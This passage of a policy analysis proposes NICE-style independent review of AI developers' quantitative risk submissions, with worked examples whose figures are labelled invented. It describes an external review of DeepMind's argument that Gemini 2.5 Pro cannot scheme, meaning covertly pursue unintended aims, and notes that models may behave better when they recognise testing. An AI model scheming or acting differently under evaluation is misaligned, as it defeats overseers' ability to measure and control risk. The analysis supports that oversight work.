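| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| US federal framework | Announced June 2026 | None; developers may give the government early access to models | At the developer's choice |

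The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or they search early enough and still cannot find suitable evaluators. Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but they may do so in words such as "moderate".

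California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator could use this against a developer that misreported a test, but would find it hard to prove that a risk rating of "low" was false. The same law protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

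New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors usually check whether an organisation has followed its stated procedures. Unless the Illinois auditors go further, a developer could pass the audit with a risk rating that nobody has tried to reproduce.

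A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see new models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Within weeks the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Officials may be recalculating developers' estimates, but no published rule requires it.

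None of these laws and codes, as published, requires anyone to recalculate a developer's estimate, and most submissions contain no calculation that anyone could redo.

### Numerical models of AI risk

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as tracing the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, then estimating how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a non-profit. They draw on methods from older industries, such as fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

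Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a way to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and SaferAI has applied it to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack. In simplified form, the calculation multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. These figures are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI, reviewer's version |
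|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Attacks by each in a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Damage per success | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Expected damage in a year | £10 million | £22.5 million | £16.5 million |

The reviewer has changed only the chance of success, which lowers the extra damage due to AI from £12.5 million to £6.5 million. The two sides could then argue about that one input, as Lilly and its reviewers argued about the number of pemetrexed cycles.

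SaferAI gets its inputs by asking experts how likely an attacker with AI is to complete each step of an attack, given the AI's scores on two benchmarks, or standard tests, of hacking ability. Its researchers regard this link between scores and probabilities as the main limitation. Some of the experts thought the benchmark task they saw had little to do with the step they were judging. SaferAI plans to add evidence from simulated networks and records of real incidents.

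Small errors in these judgements also compound. If an attack needs six independent steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 4.7% of attempts. At 70% per step, the figure is 11.8%. An expert could easily be unsure whether to choose 60% or 70%, yet using the higher figure for every step multiplies the expected damage by 2.5.

Even when experts supply all the numbers, breaking the estimate into parts lets a reviewer find the part that matters most and look for better evidence on it. Asking the experts only for the total would be simpler but wouldn't allow this, although the breakdown doesn't by itself make the estimate accurate. Nuclear engineers started in a similar position. The first systematic probabilistic study of American reactor safety appeared in 1975, and three years later an independent review found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty.

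SaferAI's first risk models cover misuse by human attackers, and police and insurers at least have records of past attacks. Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.2 mainly concerns harm that an AI model might cause on its own initiative. No comparable record of that harm exists, so the inputs to a numerical model of it would depend even more on judgement.

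## What a comparable review of AI risk submissions would need

No one appears to have proposed that outsiders review AI risk submissions the way NICE's review groups check companies' models. The closest link is the University of Sheffield's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*, which describes a study of the problems that health products using frontier AI will pose for NICE. But several teams have compared AI oversight with oversight in other industries, and some of their proposals come close to NICE's arrangement.

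### Proposals borrowed from other fields

According to AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, the pharmaceutical industry was largely opaque before the FDA, the American drug regulator, existed. The agency's demands for research and documentation have taught the public a good deal about how drugs work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) suggests that governments could require developers to have an independent party assess their models' risks and report what access it had, what methods it used and what it found.

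*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from food testing, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing, in which a company hires hackers to attack its systems. It recommends that outside experts with access to confidential information verify AI developers' safety claims and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. It does not look at health technology appraisal.

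A compliance review is narrower, because an outsider checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. In the most minimal one, an accounting firm does the review, and the developer announces that it took place but doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. A developer with a weak framework could pass even the most thorough version, because the review doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate.

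Touzet and colleagues come closest to NICE's division of roles. They sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares the result with a tolerance set in advance. They build on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which would apply the nuclear and aviation industries' risk modelling methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among some participants in a workshop of 22 experts, who thought developers should build at least the basic risk model and outsiders should be able to validate, challenge or extend it. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote both papers and the auditing and compliance-review proposals, so the four are not independent support for the idea.

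*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of such a review. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and some awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

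Barrett and colleagues disputed the need for stealth by pointing to two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Both happened without stealth, through access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. NICE's reviewers make the same sort of objection to a model's structure. But Barrett and colleagues could not show how much their objection raised the estimated risk, because DeepMind had not quantified the risk.

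### What to calculate, and with what

NICE's record suggests eight requirements for a review that could show this. One is that both sides agree on the quantity to estimate. The two sides in the lecanemab appraisal could argue about particular inputs because both had calculated cost per QALY. For AI, the quantity could be the number of serious incidents a model is expected to cause each year. Someone would have to define "serious". DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Developers are far from making such a calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework, which uses the same "High" and "Critical" categories as OpenAI's, at 9% for its risk modelling method.

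A reference case would set the rules for the calculation, such as the period it covers, whether it includes the developer's internal use, and which tools the model has. It would also have to specify the comparator, a frequent weakness of submissions to NICE. Homewood and colleagues note that some AI developers define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have already released. If five developers each report only the risk their own model adds to the other four, all five can report almost no added risk while the five models together create a large one. The reference case should therefore require developers to report the total risk as well as the risk their own model adds.

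Reviewers also need a risk model they can run. As the Court of Appeal reasoned in the Eisai case, a reader without one can see a questionable assumption but cannot tell how much it matters. The model could be a small spreadsheet. Reviewers could test it much as NICE's reviewers are advised to test manufacturers' models, for instance by setting the number of attacks to zero and checking that no incidents remain. They need the underlying records as well, because METR found the mistake in Anthropic's employee survey only by asking about individual answers.

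### Who reviews, and on what terms

A developer that picks and pays its reviewer can replace a strict reviewer. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an energy company with fraudulent accounts that paid its auditor about as much for consulting ($27 million) as for auditing ($25 million). They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work. NICE's appraisals provide some evidence, since companies pay for them but do not choose their reviewers.

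Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of reviewers as a topic for research. Random assignment would also let a regulator find out whether stricter reviewers lead to safer releases, a benefit that NICE's arrangement lacks.

Reviewers need a right to ask questions, and companies need to face a consequence for not answering. NICE, for example, can stop an appraisal. Barrett and colleagues had almost no contact with DeepMind, so they spent much of their time reconstructing what was missing, such as how the system fits into the company's work. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the argument early and asked for the missing material. The rules must also protect employees who answer, given what happened at OpenAI. Homewood and colleagues suggest an internal liaison to manage contact with reviewers. That would save time, but a liaison who decides which employees the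 reviewers meet could hide a problem.

Setting a timetable is harder. A NICE review group gets about eight weeks. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers each worked one day a week for three months. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a year-long appraisal of Mythos 5 would have ended after its successor arrived.

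Reviewers could examine the risk model itself between releases, when nobody is waiting for a decision, and then re-run it with new test results for each release. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted updates after events such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption, as well as on a schedule. Simply cutting a review stage is risky, because more NICE appraisals have needed a second committee meeting since technical engagement ended.

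### Who decides, what outsiders see and who checks later

METR criticised Anthropic's evidence and then stated whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. At NICE, a review group criticises the evidence and a committee makes the decision. The reviewers of trastuzumab deruxtecan could therefore say that nobody's figures were good enough for a decision. A reviewer who must also approve or block a release has a reason to soften or exaggerate the criticism.

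Before seeing the submission, the decider needs to state how much risk it will tolerate. Murray and colleagues point out that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A published tolerance can still change for reasons unrelated to safety, as NICE's threshold did after a trade deal, but people saw that change coming and could object. The decider should also say how it allows for uncertainty, so that it does not count the same doubt twice by choosing cautious inputs and then lowering the tolerance.

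The published documents should include both sides' estimates, every input and the effect of each change. NICE withheld so much about lecanemab that outsiders could not recalculate a single ICER. AI developers have better reasons for secrecy, because details of a successful attack could help the next attacker. Giving reviewers access is also a risk: Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an attacker would learn very little from reading that safeguards fail in 2% of attempts, and a lot from the prompts that defeated them. Reviewers who have seen everything could state publicly whether each redaction is reasonable, as METR has done for Anthropic. The High Court's rule in the Servier case, disclosure unless there is an exceptional reason, would suit AI submissions too.

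Finally, someone has to compare the estimates with actual outcomes. This is the weakest part of NICE's record. The early studies found that companies' ICERs were lower than the assessment groups', but could not show which were right. The later check on survival curves could use only five reviewers' curves because the other reports did not show them clearly enough. Submitters and reviewers should therefore both record their predictions in a form that can be checked against outcomes later.

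### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help criminals attack a water supply. The developer expects 100 attempts a year to misuse the model this way, a 0.02 chance that the safeguards fail in any one attempt, and a 0.005 chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 serious incidents a year, or one a century. Reviewers think these chances are 0.1 and 0.01. The regulator tolerates up to 0.02 incidents a year, or one every 50 years. All these figures are invented.

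| | Safeguards fail | Attack then succeeds | Incidents a year | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's base case | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Change the success figure only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Just |
| Change the safeguards figure only | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | No |
| Reviewers' base case | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | No |

The reviewers' estimate for the safeguards is enough on its own to make the model fail, whereas it narrowly passes if only their estimate for the success of attacks is adopted. On the developer's figure for success, the safeguards could fail in up to 4% of attempts before the risk exceeded the tolerance. A regulator could therefore ask whether the failure rate might plausibly exceed 4%, without settling on an exact figure.

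The four kinds of exploratory analysis used to describe NICE reviews also apply to reviews of AI risk submissions. Which kind an analysis is depends on why the reviewers changed the figure.

| Kind of analysis | How it could arise in the example |
|---|---|
| Fixing errors | The 0.02 is the chance that one prompt gets through, but the model counts attempts of about five prompts each |
| Addressing violations | The developer tested a version with extra filters, though the reference case requires tests on the version it will release |
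| Matters of judgement | Both sides tested the right version, but the reviewers' testers got through more often; experts disagree about how often attacks succeed |
| Reviewer-preferred base case | The combined estimate of 0.1 incidents a year |

Such an error would be enough to explain the gap over safeguards. If each prompt independently has a 0.02 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096. The reviewers would have reached roughly 0.1 from the developer's own data, and the developer could hardly object. Without such a finding, both changes are matters of judgement.

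Tests could support either figure for the safeguards, but small tests would be weak evidence. Two failures in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, and ten failures with a rate of about 5% to 18%. Twenty failures in 1,000 attempts would narrow the developer's range to between 1.2% and 3.1%. The developer would still have to show that the testers were as skilled and persistent as real criminals. The reviewers could support their figure of 0.1 with results from outside testers or records of actual misuse.

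The chance that an attack succeeds is much harder to estimate. Even 1,000 realistic simulations would produce only about five successes if the developer's figure is right and ten if the reviewers' is, so chance could hide the difference. Experiments that give novices a task with and without the model's help could test individual steps of an attack, but experts would have to estimate the rest. The reviewers should spend most of their time on the safeguards, because they matter more to the decision.

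Records could settle the safeguards dispute within a year of release. The developer expects two failures in 100 attempts, and the reviewers expect ten. Suppose both sides agree beforehand that six or more failures will count in favour of the reviewers. This rule would wrongly favour the reviewers about 2% of the time if the developer's figure were correct, and wrongly favour the developer about 6% of the time if the reviewers' figure were correct. Settling the dispute by counting serious incidents would take far longer. The chance of a decade without any is about 90% on the developer's estimate and 37% on the reviewers', so such a decade would not show who was right. The yearly failure count could still be too low, because the developer can report only the failures it notices.

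### What replaces a price cut

A company can get past NICE reviewers' objections by cutting its price. An AI developer cannot lower the risk in a comparable way by cutting its price, but it can change the other inputs. On the reviewers' figures, the risk in the example has to fall by four-fifths.

| Measure | Attempts a year | Safeguards fail | Attack then succeeds | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
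| None | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Stronger safeguards | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Access for vetted customers only | 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Delay while utilities fix known weaknesses | 100 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A developer could also combine them, for example by halving the failures and cutting the attempts to 40. All three options have a downside for the developer, as a discount does for a manufacturer, so it has a reason to argue for its own figures, but it can also concede by accepting one of the options.

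New safeguards, limited access and delay are less reliable than a price discount. The committee knows exactly what a lower price does to the ICER, whereas the effect of a new safeguard is another estimate that the reviewers have to test. Limits on access are easier to verify because the developer can count its customers, but shutting out 80% of customers will stop fewer than 80% of misuse attempts if criminals try harder than other people to get in. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk.

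Staged access to an AI model resembles NICE's managed access, and the developer could collect data on misuse during each stage. NICE's agreements often left out the committee's main doubts, so an agreement for AI should start from the reviewers' list of doubts and specify which results would stop the next stage. The NHS finds it hard to withdraw a medicine, but a developer cannot withdraw a model at all once the public can download it. The agreement must therefore be in place before any step that cannot be undone.

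### Where the comparison breaks down

The models NICE reviews start from clinical trials, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes using expert judgement to fill such gaps as underexplored for frontier AI. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become harder to obtain as more attackers use AI, which would leave no baseline for measuring AI's contribution. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

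These problems are serious, but medicine has them too, to a lesser degree. The trastuzumab deruxtecan model relied mostly on untested assumptions about survival, yet its reviewers could still show which assumptions mattered. Safeguards against AI misuse can be tested directly, and for biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the baseline. Evidence is weakest for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, because neither tests nor history provide much.

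Very large harms also make average damage hard to estimate. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cause one unit of damage each and the hundredth causes 1,000. The hundredth accounts for 91% of the total, so an estimate of the average depends almost entirely on the kind of incident people know least about. A regulator could set a separate tolerance for each level of severity, with a much lower one for the worst harms. Touzet and colleagues argue that for the gravest harms the probability must be proven to be zero. They point to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which excludes probability estimates from certification because nobody can verify them. But they accept that such proof isn't possible for current AI models. A regulator that adopted their rule today would have to refuse any model that could plausibly cause such a harm, which may be right for some models.

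Some of the risk also arises before release. Few patients take a medicine before it is licensed, whereas a developer's staff may use a model for months before anyone else can. DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that meant its own researchers or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. A review timed to the release would miss this internal use. Developers would need to make a short submission before wide internal use and a full one before release, with the same tolerance covering both.

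Many people will object that the numbers are more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Participants in the workshop doubted that detailed models were worth building with such poor data. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) refers to "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible numbers, and Barrett and colleagues chose to grade the strength of DeepMind's evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The objection is sound against a single figure such as 0.01 but weaker against a range. It also does not favour using a rating such as "low" instead, which is vaguer still. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction in words such as "significantly" is harder to prove wrong, so its author learns less from mistakes. If the plausible range runs from well below the tolerance to well above it, the regulator should say that the developer has not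 made its case. Buxton and Akehurst argued that in NICE's reviews the party submitting the evidence should bear the consequences of such uncertainty, and their argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible.

The shortage of reviewers is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues think that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues' review took about four person-months. If six developers each submitted four models a year, reviewing them all at that rate would take eight full-time people, and spending five times as long on each review would take 40. Finding people without a conflict of interest may be harder. Many of the few hundred work for organisations that depend on developers for access, and government bodies struggle to match the industry's salaries.

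The structure a developer chooses for its model can also hide a risk that changing the inputs would not reveal. The example multiplies an average chance of getting past the safeguards by an average chance of success. Suppose 90 of the 100 attempts come from novices, with a 0.01 chance of getting through and a 0.001 chance of then succeeding, and ten come from experts, with chances of 0.11 and 0.041. The average chances are still 0.02 and 0.005. But because the experts are better at both steps, adding up the two groups gives about 0.046 incidents a year instead of 0.01, more than twice the tolerance. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat the steps as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Reviewers can guard against this by listing the routes to harm before they read the developer's list, as Barrett and colleagues advise, and by asking for a new structure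 when changing an input would not answer their objection. NICE has sometimes accepted a model only after the company rebuilt it.

Last, developers will learn how reviewers adjust estimates. If reviewers usually multiply an estimate by ten, a developer whose true estimate is 0.01 can submit 0.002, so that the reviewers arrive at the tolerance of 0.02 and the submission passes. An honest developer with the same estimate would end up at 0.1 and fail. Reviewers should therefore change an input only for a stated reason, never by a standard factor. The regulator could also publish how each developer's past predictions turned out, which would discourage habitually low estimates. It should do the same for the reviewers, who may grow too cautious if they are blamed only for the risks they miss.

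### A second model or a review of one

Jackson and colleagues expect AI risk to need several models. They argue that different questions need different designs, and that comparing models built on different assumptions can show which assumptions matter. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage, but if the same safeguard reduces it most in both, that may be enough for a decision.

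In NICE's first years, building a second model took about three times as long as a review, and nobody could trace the difference between the two results to particular inputs. Building two full models for every AI release would be too slow and would leave a regulator unable to explain why their results differed.

The case for a second model is nevertheless stronger for AI than for most medicines. Cancer appraisals mostly use the same three health states, so a reviewer who accepts the company's structure usually loses little. AI risk models have no standard structure, and what they omit may matter more than the inputs they use. In the example, the developer's risk model covers only criminals who use the product as customers. If thieves could copy the AI model and remove its safeguards, and this added 0.03 incidents a year, the total would exceed the tolerance even on the developer's figures.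 A reviewer who changed only the developer's two probabilities would miss this risk.

As a workable compromise, reviewers could maintain one independent model for each kind of risk, such as cyber attacks, and update it between releases when the evidence changes. METR's assessment of the four developers' internal agents is a step in this direction. For each release, reviewers would critique the developer's model and then run their own model with the developer's inputs. This would work only if the reference case required both models to define inputs such as an "attempt" in the same way, so that reviewers could swap one value at a time and see how much of the gap between the two models' results it explained. In cybersecurity, these definitions could be based on MITRE ATT&CK, a common list of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of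 control.

They also suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy, but no AI risk model has a record of predicting catastrophes, so any weights would be guesses. If one model gives 0.01 incidents a year and another gives 0.1, the average of 0.055 would be right only by luck. The regulator would do better to find out which input, or which route to an incident that one model omits, accounts for the difference.
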